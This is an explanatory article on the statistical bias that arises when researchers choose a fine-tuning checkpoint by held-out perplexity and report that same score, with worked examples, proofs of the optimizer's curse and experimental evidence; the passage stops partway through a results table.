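# Choosing a fine-tuning checkpoint by perplexity and reporting the same perplexity

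## Perplexity, checkpoints and held-out text

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text; lower is better. Researchers who fine-tune a model (continue training an existing model on a smaller, more specialised body of text) usually compute perplexity on held-out text, which is never used to update the model. They often use this perplexity both to choose which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to keep and to report the result in the paper. If they use the same text for both, the chosen checkpoint may have scored best partly because that text happened to suit it, and its reported perplexity will then tend to be lower than its perplexity on new text. Some hold that this invalidates the reported number, and others that the error is too small to matter. A different complaint is that researchers should not have used perplexity to select the checkpoint at all.

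### Loss and perplexity

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average, over the N tokens of a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

perplexity = exp(loss)

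With natural logarithms the unit of loss is the nat. Papers also call the loss negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy.

Take the sentence "The ferry left early", with one token per word, and suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/12 | 2.485 |
| ferry | 1/36 | 3.584 |
| left | 1/3 | 1.099 |
| early | 1/16 | 2.773 |

The last column adds up to 9.94. Dividing by four gives a loss of 2.485 nats, and the exponential of that is a perplexity of 12. A model that gave each of the four tokens a probability of 1/12 would score the same, which is why people read a perplexity of 12 as the uncertainty of a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. A single unlikely token can raise perplexity a lot. If the probability of "ferry" dropped to 1/3600 and the other probabilities stayed the same, the sentence's perplexity would rise from 12 to about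 38.

*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for measuring perplexity across many kinds of text, scores a collection of documents by adding up their log-probabilities and dividing by the total number of tokens, so a long document counts for more than a short one. A difference of 0.01 nats in loss is a difference of about one per cent in perplexity, such as 12 against 12.12. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, which preserves order, so selecting by either gives the same checkpoint, as *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes, apart from numerical ties.

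Tokenisation affects perplexity because the average is per token. If another tokeniser split "ferry" in two and the sentence kept the same total probability, the sum of 9.94 would be spread over five tokens and the perplexity would be 7.3. Context length matters because a model predicts better with more preceding text. In Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, the language model GPT-2 large scores 19.44 on a standard test text cut into separate blocks and 16.44 when the blocks overlap. Tokenisation and context length normally stay the same within a run, so they don't affect the choice among its checkpoints. But the reported figure can be compared with other people's only if both match, so Magnusson and colleagues recommend fixing the vocabulary and the evaluation format before comparing models.

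### What a run saves and what survives

A fine-tuning run processes the training text in small batches and adjusts the model's weights after each one. A full pass through the text is called an epoch. At intervals the software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The checkpoint usually also includes the state of the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the random number generator, so that an interrupted run can resume where it stopped, but scoring uses only the weights.

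Loss on the training text tends to keep falling for as long as the run lasts, while held-out loss usually falls for a while and then rises. Cho's lecture notes, *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015), explain why. Any finite sample contains both regularities of the language and accidents of that sample. Early updates mostly fit the regularities, which lowers the loss on any similar text. Later updates increasingly fit the accidents of the training sample, which raises the held-out loss because the held-out text has different accidents.

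In fine-tuning the turn can come very early. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports runs that trained language-model agents to imitate a stronger model's demonstrations, with held-out loss measured on demonstrations for 818 other tasks. In 10 of the 11 imitation-only runs that logged a curve, the checkpoint from the first epoch had the lowest held-out loss. After that the loss rose in steps, one at each epoch boundary. The timing suggests memorisation, since an epoch boundary is where the model starts to meet the same examples again. (The agents' success at their tasks peaked in the third epoch or later, which is a problem for anyone who selects by loss.)

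Researchers commonly use one of two methods to find the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. With early stopping, they measure held-out loss periodically and end the run when it stops improving. A single bad reading may be noise, so most implementations wait before stopping. The version in Hugging Face's *Callbacks* has a "patience" setting, the number of evaluations without improvement that it tolerates, and an optional threshold for how large an improvement must be to count. With the other method, researchers complete the planned run and then keep the checkpoint with the best held-out score. Early stopping saves computing time but can miss a later recovery. In *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) point to cases where held-out performance jumps long after learning appears to have finished, and doubt that early stopping is always good practice.

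The two procedures have much the same effect on the reported number, because each returns the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss among those it evaluates. A researcher who wants to avoid selection can keep the last checkpoint, saved at the planned end of training. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses this checkpoint as its reference because choosing it requires no held-out data.

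### What common software does

Trainer is the training program in Hugging Face's open-source library Transformers. According to the *Transformers documentation*, version 5 of the library by default saves a checkpoint every 500 updates but does not evaluate the model during training or select a checkpoint. If a user sets `load_best_model_at_end` to true, Trainer reloads the checkpoint with the best evaluation score when training ends. That score is the evaluation loss unless the user names another metric.

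Hugging Face's *Trainer features* includes a recipe for choosing a checkpoint by perplexity. Trainer saves a new checkpoint only when evaluation perplexity improves and loads the best one at the end. The recipe has to specify that lower is better, because Trainer otherwise assumes that higher is better for any metric whose name does not end in "loss" and would keep the checkpoint with the worst perplexity.

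Hugging Face's official fine-tuning guide, *Causal language modeling*, is an example of the reporting half of this practice. Its code takes 5,000 examples from a question-and-answer dataset, sets aside a fifth of them as "test", and passes that fifth to Trainer, which evaluates the model on it after every epoch. After training, the code calls `evaluate()` on the same data and prints the exponential of the loss, a perplexity of 49.61.

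The guide's perplexity of 49.61 does not come from a selected checkpoint, because the guide leaves best-checkpoint loading off. If a user turns it on, matches the saving schedule to the evaluation schedule and changes nothing else, the program will choose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on the "test" fifth and print that checkpoint's perplexity on the same fifth. By default, `evaluate()` uses the original evaluation data. The library does not require this reuse, and Trainer has a separate `predict()` method that takes a test set and labels the resulting metrics "test", as Hugging Face documents.

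Some users choose a checkpoint by evaluation loss and then evaluate it on the same data. In *Unexpected behavior of load_best_model_at_end in Trainer*, a post on the company's forum, a user who had turned on best-checkpoint loading by evaluation loss complained that `evaluate()` after training did not return the lowest loss from the run. This is a sensible way to check that the right weights were loaded, but when loading works, the loss shown at the end is the same minimum that was used to choose the checkpoint. An older thread, *How to evaluate all model ckpts when using `run_language_modeling` with trainer?*, dates from before Trainer could select checkpoints and already describes evaluating them all and keeping the best as "the common practice". Forum posts show that people do this, but not how often the resulting figure is published.

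Researchers can also select hyperparameters on held-out text. Trainer's hyperparameter search, which tries settings such as the learning rate, runs 100 trials by default and minimises the evaluation loss if the user supplies no metric. A researcher who uses one held-out set to choose first the settings and then the checkpoint has chosen from many more candidates than the final run's checkpoints.

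### Training, selection and test sets

The standard remedy is to split the data into three sets. Researchers update the weights on the training set and choose among candidate models on the selection set, usually called the validation or development set. They use the test set only to score the model they have chosen.

Cho argues for a test set with the same reasoning that supports early stopping. Training loss becomes a biased guide to performance on new text, so the researcher uses held-out text, the selection set, to decide when to stop. But the chosen stopping point may partly reflect chance features of the selection set, so a further sample is needed to judge the result. Cho tells students that "you must never look at a test set" until they absolutely need to, for instance to present a result. Cotterell and colleagues likewise ask that the final measurement use data that had no influence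 on the choice of parameters. A selection set does not meet that condition, because it was used to choose the checkpoint, even though it was never used to update the parameters.

A split's name does not reliably indicate its role. The fifth of the data that the Hugging Face guide calls "test" becomes a selection set once a choice depends on it, and a file called "validation" can serve as a test set if the researcher fixed every choice before opening it.

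Reusing a selection set is sometimes confused with training on the test data, which is a worse fault. A model trained on the test text can memorise whole passages, and its perplexity on them can fall far below its perplexity on new text. With reuse, the held-out text affects the final model only through the choice of checkpoint. Picking one of 20 checkpoints can carry at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about the selection set into the final model, which is far too little to memorise a paragraph.

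The other fault is leakage into pretraining, which means the test text was already in the original model's pretraining data, often without the fine-tuner's knowledge. Magnusson and colleagues deal with this in their own baseline models by searching the pretraining data for paragraphs that exactly match the evaluation text, ignoring very short ones, and removing every document that contains a match. Reuse and leakage need different remedies. Splitting the held-out text into a selection half and a test half fixes reuse, but if all of it was in the pretraining data, both halves are contaminated. Keeping the last checkpoint doesn't help with leakage either, because every checkpoint starts from the same contaminated model.

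### What a reported perplexity might show

Suppose a paper says that a fine-tuned model "achieves a perplexity of 11.8". Readers may interpret this in at least three ways, and checkpoint selection affects each differently.

The narrowest reading is that this saved checkpoint will have a perplexity of about 11.8 on new text from the same source. This is a claim about the checkpoint's true loss, which is the loss it would have on unlimited new text from that source. The restriction to the same source is important. Magnusson and colleagues found that one model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that overlapped with it in subject. They give this as an example of how differences in the collectors' processing of the text can matter, as well as differences in the writing.

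A reader who plans to use the method will care more about the results to expect from fine-tuning the same model on the same data with a new random seed than about the score of one checkpoint. Cotterell and colleagues note that results can vary a great deal between runs of the same procedure, and that even the order of the training data can have a large effect. A clean test score measures how good one checkpoint is, but it is only weak evidence of how well another run would do.

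Perplexity is only a proxy for how well a model summarises case notes or writes code. Magnusson and colleagues warn against assuming that a better fit to a kind of text means more skill at what the people who write it value. A fresh test set would give a less biased estimate of perplexity, but it would not make perplexity a better measure of usefulness.

### One run, 20 checkpoints

In a hypothetical example, a researcher fine-tunes a model once, saves K = 20 checkpoints, and scores them all on the same 200 held-out documents. The documents are equally long and drawn independently from the source that will also supply any future text. All 20 checkpoints come from the flat stretch near the bottom of the held-out curve, and each has a true perplexity of exactly 12, or a loss of 2.485 nats.

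The researcher doesn't know that. What she has is 20 estimates, each of which differs somewhat from 12 because 200 documents are only a sample. Write the measured loss of checkpoint k as L̂ₖ. She keeps the checkpoint with the smallest L̂ₖ, discards the other 19, and reports

perplexity = exp(min L̂ₖ), with the minimum taken over k = 1, …, 20.

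## The case that a score used for choosing cannot be the score reported

The researcher with 20 checkpoints reports exp(min L̂ₖ) as if it were an ordinary measurement of the checkpoint she kept. On the strict view she is wrong to do so, however small the error turns out to be. She can use her 200 documents to choose a checkpoint or to measure one she chose some other way, but not both, because the chance features of the sample that made one checkpoint look best also affect its reported score.

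People who hold this view usually argue that the reported score must be independent of the choice, as Cho does in asking for a third data set. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, warns that a test set becomes "an implicit part of the training process" once it guides the choice of models, and is then no longer an independent measure of how well a model generalises. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, write that a validation error that someone has minimised "should not be used for performance estimation". *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a simulation study from chemistry, calls error estimates from the data that chose the model "untrustworthy".

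Brain-imaging experiments produce far more measurements than anyone can publish, so researchers select the interesting ones to report. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls an analysis circular, or "double dipping", when it uses the same data for both steps. The resulting statistics are distorted unless they are inherently independent of the selection. MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, illustrates this with a simulated brain region that responds equally to two conditions, A and B. If researchers locate the region by contrasting A with another condition, D, and then measure it on the same data, they find a difference between A and B that looks statistically significant (p < 0.01). The distortion disappears if they locate the region on independent data. The selection criterion and the reported statistic only overlap in this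 simulation, but they are the same number when someone chooses a checkpoint by perplexity and reports that perplexity.

An example in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* makes the mechanism easier to see. Researchers find that a population of neurons fires no faster after some manipulation than before. They then split the neurons by their baseline firing rate, and the slow group now appears to speed up. Some neurons were in the slow group only because of a chance low reading, which did not recur. A checkpoint with the lowest of 20 losses is in the same position. (This is also about the simplest case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, since nothing has gone wrong here except sampling error.)

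### Why the lowest score is too low on average

The central result has a short proof. Let μₖ be the true loss of checkpoint k and L̂ₖ its measured loss on the selection set. Suppose the selection set is a random sample from the source and was not used in training. Then each checkpoint's measured loss is correct on average, so E[L̂ₖ] = μₖ, where E is the average over all the selection sets the researcher might have drawn.

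Whatever sample she draws, the smallest of the measurements cannot exceed any particular one of them:

min L̂ₖ ≤ L̂ⱼ, for every checkpoint j.

Averaging both sides over possible samples gives E[min L̂ₖ] ≤ μⱼ. Since this is true for every j, it is true for the best checkpoint:

E[min L̂ₖ] ≤ min μₖ.

So the expected minimum of several noisy measurements is at most the smallest of their expectations. Now let s be the checkpoint she keeps. Its true loss cannot be lower than that of the best checkpoint, which gives

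E[L̂ₛ] ≤ min μₖ ≤ E[μₛ].

Optimism is the right-hand end of this chain minus the left, so it is never negative. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the same proof for quantities where higher is better, and compares reporting the score used for choosing to quoting the best grade from several exams.

Optimism has two parts. The reported loss tends to be lower than the best checkpoint's true loss because of luck in the measurement, and the kept checkpoint's true loss may be higher than the best checkpoint's because the researcher sometimes keeps the wrong one. If 20 checkpoints are equally good, none is the wrong choice, so all of the optimism comes from the measurement.

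The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed or independent of one another, and it holds for any number of checkpoints from two up. Optimism is zero only if the truly best checkpoint has the lowest measured loss, or ties for it, on practically every sample she could draw. The result is about averages, so in a single run the reported loss may still be too high if the selection documents happen to be hard.

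Decision analysts call this result the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker who has estimates of the value of several alternatives and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, she should expect the alternative she chooses to be worth less, on average, than its estimate. The paper's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior estimate of what such alternatives are worth. Ben-Haim objects that the prior has to come from somewhere. For the 20 checkpoints, the right prior would be that they are all the same, and the researcher would then do best to report the average of the 20 scores, which is unbiased, but she has no way of knowing that the checkpoints are the same.

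### How the size depends on shared error

The proof doesn't determine the size of the optimism, which depends heavily on how correlated the checkpoints' errors are. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally valuable alternatives, and their example also works for losses. Suppose two checkpoints have the same true loss, and each measurement is equally likely to be too low or too high by 0.01 nats. If the errors are independent, at least one measurement is too low three times in four, and the smaller measurement is 0.005 nats too low on average. If the errors are always the same, the smaller measurement is equally likely to be too low or too high, so its average error is zero.

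For K checkpoints, suppose that all have the same true loss μ, that their errors are Gaussian with standard deviation t, and that the errors of any two of them have correlation r, somewhere between 0 and 1. Such errors can always be written as a shared part plus a part peculiar to each checkpoint:

L̂ₖ = μ + t × (√r × S + √(1 − r) × Zₖ),

where S and all the Zₖ are independent standard normal variables. Since r and 1 − r add up to 1, each error has standard deviation t. Two checkpoints have only S in common, which makes their correlation r.

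S is the same for every checkpoint, so it raises or lowers all K scores together and has no influence on which is smallest:

min L̂ₖ = μ + t × √r × S + t × √(1 − r) × min Zₖ.

The average of S is zero. The average of min Zₖ is −m(K), where m(K) is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables, because the normal distribution is symmetric. Therefore

optimism = t × √(1 − r) × m(K).

| K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
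|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(K) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

The last factor grows slowly with the number of checkpoints. A researcher who saves 100 checkpoints instead of 20 raises the optimism by about a third, other things being equal. She can halve the optimism by collecting four times as many documents, because t is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

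The part of the sampling error that all checkpoints share remains in the reported perplexity, but selection does not make it worse. If the 200 documents happen to be easy, all 20 checkpoints score well on them and the reported perplexity is too low. Easy documents would lower the perplexity of a checkpoint picked in advance just as much, on average, and another sample might equally well have been hard. Selection adds bias only through the rest of the error, which arises when the documents happen to suit one checkpoint better than another, such as checkpoint 14 better than checkpoint 9.

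Lones gives an example at the other extreme, in which someone trains ten models by cross-validation, tests each on a different tenth of the data, and keeps the one with the best score. That model may simply have had the easiest tenth, and this difference in difficulty does not cancel when the scores are compared. Checkpoints from one run, however, are scored on the same documents, and a document full of rare names is hard for all of them, so r should be high.

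Researchers don't usually report r, but anyone with each checkpoint's loss on each document can estimate the optimism without it. The difference between two checkpoints' measured losses has a standard deviation of t × √(2(1 − r)), and the optimism is m(K)/√2 times that. To estimate this standard deviation, a researcher can subtract one checkpoint's loss from the other's on each document, find the standard deviation of those differences and divide it by the square root of the number of documents.

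### The 20 checkpoints worked out

Every checkpoint in the example has a true perplexity of 12. To estimate the optimism, we assume that a checkpoint's loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across documents, so its perplexity is about 7.3 on a document one standard deviation easier than average and about 19.8 on a document one standard deviation harder. With 200 documents, t = 0.5/√200 = 0.035 nats. The table also assumes a correlation of r = 0.95 for checkpoints whose losses are high on mostly the same documents, and r = 0 for checkpoints whose losses are uncorrelated across documents.

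| Documents (assumed) | r (assumed) | t, in nats | Optimism, in nats | True perplexity | Reported perplexity, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.066 | 12 | 11.23 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 12 | 11.82 |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 12 | 11.98 |

The reported figures are exponentials of the average reported loss. (The average of the reported perplexities is slightly higher, because the exponential curves upwards, but at these values of t the difference is less than 0.01.)

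The row with r = 0 would apply to 20 models each scored on a different set of 200 documents. For checkpoints of one run it is an outer limit, because it implies that the loss difference between two checkpoints varies by 0.71 nats from one document to the next, more than the loss itself does. The difference varies by 0.16 nats at r = 0.95 and by 0.07 at r = 0.99. Equal correlation between all pairs is also a simplification, since neighbouring checkpoints have more in common than distant ones.

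At r = 0.95, selection lowers the measured perplexity by 0.18 on average, which is less than the ordinary sampling error. A single checkpoint picked in advance would have a measured perplexity of 12 ± 0.42. With selection, the reported figure is too low in about two-thirds of runs, compared with half without it. At r = 0, it is too low in nearly every run.

Error bars do not correct the bias. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019), an economics paper on estimates for the best policy in a trial or the best-performing investment strategy, shows that selection biases the estimates and also makes conventional confidence intervals unreliable. In the example, how unreliable they are depends on shared error. The usual 95 per cent interval around the winning loss contains the true value about 60 per cent of the time at r = 0 and about 93 per cent of the time at r = 0.95.

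### When the checkpoints really differ

So far all the candidates have been equally good, which Smith and Winkler call "in a sense, the worst possible case". If one checkpoint is much better than the rest, it has the lowest measured loss on nearly every sample. It is then chosen almost regardless of the errors in its score, so those errors average out as they would for a checkpoint picked in advance.

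Smith and Winkler quantified this for three alternatives whose true values are evenly spaced and whose estimates have independent normal errors. The table gives the spacing and the expected disappointment (the counterpart of optimism), both in units of the errors' standard deviation.

| Spacing between true values | Expected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
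| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

These values come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original paper, in which a simulation error made the disappointment fall off much too fast. The original gave 0.22 at a spacing of 1, for example, and 0.05 at a spacing of 2. Those figures still circulate, for instance in Ben-Haim's lecture notes, and they overstate how well real differences protect against disappointment.

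For checkpoints, the relevant unit of spacing is t × √(1 − r), because the shared error cancels here as well. With 200 documents and r = 0.95, one unit is 0.0079 nats. If three checkpoints are spaced three units apart, with true perplexities of 12, 12.29 and 12.58, the optimism is below 0.001 nats. If they are one unit apart, with true perplexities of 12, 12.1 and 12.19, the optimism is still nearly two thirds of what it would be if all three were equal.

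K should therefore count only the checkpoints on the flat stretch near the bottom of the held-out curve, where true losses differ by less than the unshared error. Checkpoints from the first, steep part of a run have no realistic chance of being chosen and add almost nothing to the optimism. If a run saves 20 checkpoints but only four or five are on the flat stretch, the formula with K = 20 overstates the optimism.

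### A limit that does not depend on equal checkpoints

The formula requires equal true losses and equal correlations, and no real run has either. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a bound that requires neither. In the notation used here it is

|E[L̂ₛ − μₛ]| ≤ σ × √(2I).

The number σ describes the size of the measurement errors. These errors must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that their extreme values are no more likely than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the errors are normally distributed, σ equals t. I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice of checkpoint and the measured losses. It measures how much the choice depends on chance variation in the sample.

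When the measured losses alone determine the choice, I equals the entropy of the choice, which measures how unpredictable the winner is from one selection set to another. The entropy for K candidates is at most ln K, so the bias is at most σ × √(2 ln K). For 20 checkpoints, ln K is 3.0 nats (4.3 bits), so the bias in the reported loss is at most 2.45 standard deviations. If the 20 checkpoints are independent and equally good, the exact bias is 1.87 standard deviations. The bound becomes nearly exact as the number of independent Gaussian candidates grows.

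With t = 0.035, the bound limits the optimism to 0.087 nats, whatever the correlations and true losses. In the worst case, a checkpoint with a true perplexity of 12 would then have a reported perplexity of about 11.0 on average. The bound is loose for checkpoints of one run because σ includes the shared error, which has no effect on the choice. If the errors divide into a shared and an unshared part, as in the derivation above, the bound can be applied to the unshared part alone. At r = 0.95 it then gives 0.019 nats, or a reported perplexity of about 11.77, compared with 11.82 from the exact formula.

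The entropy is also lower when real differences between checkpoints make the same one win on most selection sets. If one checkpoint wins on 95 per cent of possible selection sets and a single rival wins on the other 5 per cent, the entropy is 0.2 nats, and the bound falls from 2.45 to 0.63 standard deviations. If the choice does not depend on the measurements, I is zero and so is the bias. This happens when a researcher decides beforehand to keep the last checkpoint, or chooses on one half of the held-out documents and reports on the other, statistically independent half.

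Russo and Zou developed the bound for exploratory data analysis, where it is often unclear how many candidates there were. They imagine two analysts with measurements of 2,000 genes and of body weight at three times. Alice decides in advance which change in weight to study and reports the gene that correlates with it most strongly. Bob looks at some plots before picking a change in weight that seems promising. He computes no more correlations than Alice does, but he could have reported any of 6,000, and all of those count as candidates in the framework. A researcher who glances at a few held-out curves before settling on a learning rate is in Bob's position, and her candidates include checkpoints from runs she abandoned.

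The assumption of thin-tailed errors is a real restriction, because σ may be very large or not exist if a few unusual documents dominate the average. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) extends the approach to heavy-tailed measurements by replacing mutual information with other measures of dependence. The proof that optimism is never negative still holds, because it requires only that the averages exist.

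### Experiments where the right answer is known

Two experiments show the effect in procedures that researchers actually used. They tested classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories, not language models. The experiments confirm the mechanism, but their data sets are small and the sizes of the effects do not carry over to fine-tuning.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tuned classifiers on simulated gene-expression data that was pure noise. Each data set had 40 samples, 20 in each of two classes, with 6,000 features per sample. Because the features were noise, no classifier could do better than 50 per cent error on new samples. They generated at least 1,000 data sets for each simulation and tried two methods. One, shrunken centroids, assigns a sample to the class with the nearer average profile, after pulling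 the two averages together by an adjustable amount. The other, a support vector machine, draws a boundary between the classes and has two settings to adjust.

For each data set, they tried a range of settings and estimated the error of each by cross-validation, training on most of the samples, testing on the rest, and repeating until every sample had been left out for testing. They then used the setting with the lowest estimate to train a classifier on all 40 samples, and measured the classifier's true error on 20,000 new samples.

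| | Shrunken centroids | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cross-validation error, on average | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Error on 20,000 new samples, on average | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Data sets where the reported error was below 30% | 18.5% | 22.2% |
| Data sets where it was too low by more than 20 points | 22.2% | 25.3% |

On about one data set in five, then, a researcher who reported the winning score would have claimed an error rate below 30 per cent for a classifier that did no better than chance. Varma and Simon modelled their method on a published support-vector method whose results had themselves been reported in this way, with only the minimum cross-validation error and no independent test.

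The null data correspond to the flat stretch of a held-out curve, where all the candidates are equally good and any apparent winner is due to chance. But the measurement was far noisier than a typical perplexity. With 40 samples, each mistake changes the error rate by 2.5 percentage points, and an error rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 8 points even if the 40 predictions are independent. The biases of 12.2 and 8.3 points are therefore roughly one to one and a half standard errors, about what the formula gives for a handful of candidates.

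Varma and Simon argue that the bias comes from variability in the error estimates, so they expect it under any resampling scheme. If K settings have the same true error, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, they calculate that the lowest estimate is below the true error with probability 1 − (1/2)^K. For K = 20, the lowest estimate would fail to be below the true error only about once in a million times. The calculation assumes independent estimates, which they do not state, and it should not be applied to checkpoints. With r = 0.95, the corresponding probability is the two in three given above.

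Cawley and Talbot come closer to checkpoint selection in one of their experiments. They trained a classifier on a fixed set of 256 cases with a grid of settings, and scored every setting on a separate validation set of 64 cases. The data were synthetic, so they also knew each setting's true error. They repeated the scoring with 100 different validation sets. Each setting's average validation error was very close to its true error, so the measurement was approximately unbiased. But the validation error of the selected setting was, in their words, "strongly biased, having been directly minimised during model selection". This result illustrates the inequality E[min L̂ₖ] ≤ min μₖ. When they enlarged the validation sets to 256 cases, the selected settings clustered more tightly around the true optimum.

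They then turned to 13 benchmark data sets, most of them with 100 different divisions into training and test data. They tuned the settings once on all the available data, then estimated the error by cross-validation with those settings fixed. They compared this with tuning afresh inside each round of cross-validation, so that the cases left out for testing never influenced the settings. The fixed settings gave a lower error on all 13 benchmarks, and the gap was more than twice its standard error on 11 of them. It ranged from 0.02 percentage points to 1.19 on breast-cancer data, where the error was 26.28 per cent with fixed settings and 27.47 per cent with fresh tuning. A small part of the gap may be genuine, because the fixed settings were tuned on somewhat more data. Still, the classifier had only two settings to tune, and the test cases could affect the result only through them.

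A gap of about one percentage point can matter when comparing methods. Cawley and Talbot observe that many of the gaps were about as large as the differences between competing methods. They also compared three classifiers using an unbiased evaluation and found average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08 over the benchmarks, which gave no evidence that the classifiers differed. They then re-evaluated one of the three under a more lenient protocol that was common in the literature, tuning on the first five divisions of the data and using the median settings for all of them. Its average rank improved to 1.23, a statistically significant lead that they describe as "entirely spurious". Reusing data does not explain all of the improvement, however. Taking a median also makes the settings more stable, and an advantage remained when Cawley and Talbot repeated the exercise on artificial data with no test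 case used twice.

### Choosing well and reporting fairly

The chosen checkpoint will often be the best one. If the measurements are equally precise and nothing else distinguishes the checkpoints, it is sensible to keep the one with the lowest measured loss. In Smith and Winkler's example, this rule finds the best of three alternatives 73 per cent of the time, even when they are only one standard deviation apart, but the winning score is still too favourable by 0.54 standard deviations on average.

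With 20 equally good checkpoints, the researcher cannot make a bad choice, yet at r = 0.95 she reports a perplexity of 11.82 on average for a model whose perplexity is 12. The reply justifies her choice of checkpoint, but it doesn't make the reported perplexity accurate.

Statisticians have long distinguished between using held-out data to choose a model and using it to assess one. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits Stone with first separating "cross-validatory choice" from "cross-validatory assessment". Cawley and Talbot argue that unbiasedness is relatively unimportant for choosing. A criterion that understated every checkpoint's loss by 0.1 nats would still rank the checkpoints correctly, whereas an unbiased but very noisy one might rank them in almost any order. Bias matters more for reporting, where the same understatement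 would turn a perplexity of 12 into 10.9.

The mathematics shows only that the winning score is biased in a known direction, by no more than an amount that anyone can calculate from the number of candidates and the size of the measurement errors. This is a narrower claim than that the score is invalid. If a researcher published K, t and r along with her perplexity, readers could estimate the likely bias, though they would overcorrect if her checkpoints were not equally good. Readers who are told only that the model "achieves a perplexity of 11.8" can't make even that rough correction. The strict rule makes the calculation unnecessary, because a score on fresh documents is unbiased however many candidates there were and however closely their errors agreed.

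## The case that the inflation is too small to matter

People who defend the practice usually accept that the winning score is biased, but they think the bias is small. In the example with 20 checkpoints and r = 0.95, the bias was less than half the sampling error. They argue that a reader who tolerates the larger error has little reason to object to the smaller one, especially if selection improves every method's score by about the same amount and the better method still comes out ahead.

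The most direct evidence comes from Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), who trained 36,000 models for *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* to measure the effect of choosing settings on the same data used to report results. They found a real but mostly small effect, and want researchers to feel free to tune on the test set as long as they disclose it.

### Well-known models and the development set

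Textbooks forbid this kind of reuse, but Fregonara and colleagues list several prominent projects that do it. One reason is that benchmark organisers often withhold the test labels. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, keeps its test labels on a server, so many researchers treat the development set as the test set.

When Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned the language model BERT on GLUE, they tried four learning rates on each task and kept the one that did best on the development set. Because the larger BERT model was sometimes unstable on small datasets, they also restarted fine-tuning several times with new random seeds and kept the model that did best on the same set. Both steps are only selection, and a score from GLUE's server would still be independent of them. RoBERTa is another language model fine-tuned on GLUE. According to Fregonara and colleagues, its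 developers kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and reported accuracy on that same split, which is the practice at issue here with accuracy in place of perplexity.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021), a study of how much BERT's results vary when the model is retrained from scratch, tried four learning rates per task and reported the best development-set score. PyTorch's official example code for ImageNet scores the model on the validation images after every epoch and keeps the best checkpoint, and most ImageNet papers report results on those same images. If selecting and reporting on the same data seriously distorted results, much published work would be affected.

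### Choosing twice from the same 30 models

For each run of their experiment, Fregonara and colleagues drew a training set at random, with replacement, from a pool of examples. This left out a little over a third of the pool. They shuffled the leftover examples and split them into a validation half and a test half. Then they drew 30 random settings, each a combination of values such as the learning rate, weight decay, length of training and random seed. They trained a model with each setting and scored all 30 models on both halves.

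They then chose a model twice, once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy, and compared the two choices on the test half:

gap = test accuracy of the model chosen on test data − test accuracy of the model chosen on validation data.

Both choices came from the same 30 trained models, so only the data used for choosing differed. The study made this comparison 30 times for each of eight architectures on each of five benchmarks. MNIST-1D is a small set of artificial signals based on handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The other three are GLUE tasks: RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). The GLUE experiments involved fine-tuning pretrained language models with 12 to 142 million parameters, so they come closest to choosing a fine-tuning checkpoint.

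The gap can never be negative, because no model beats the test-chosen one on the test half. The average gap equals the optimism, measured in accuracy instead of loss, for two reasons. The two halves are equally large and come from the same source, so models chosen on one are on average as good as models chosen on the other. The validation-chosen model's test accuracy is also an unbiased estimate of its true accuracy.

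| Benchmark | Test examples per run, about | Average gap, in points | Run-to-run standard deviation, in points | Runs with no gap | Changes in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | 41.2% | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 | 48.3% | none |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 | 25.8% | none |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | 12.9% | one pair |
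| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 | 20.0% | one pair |

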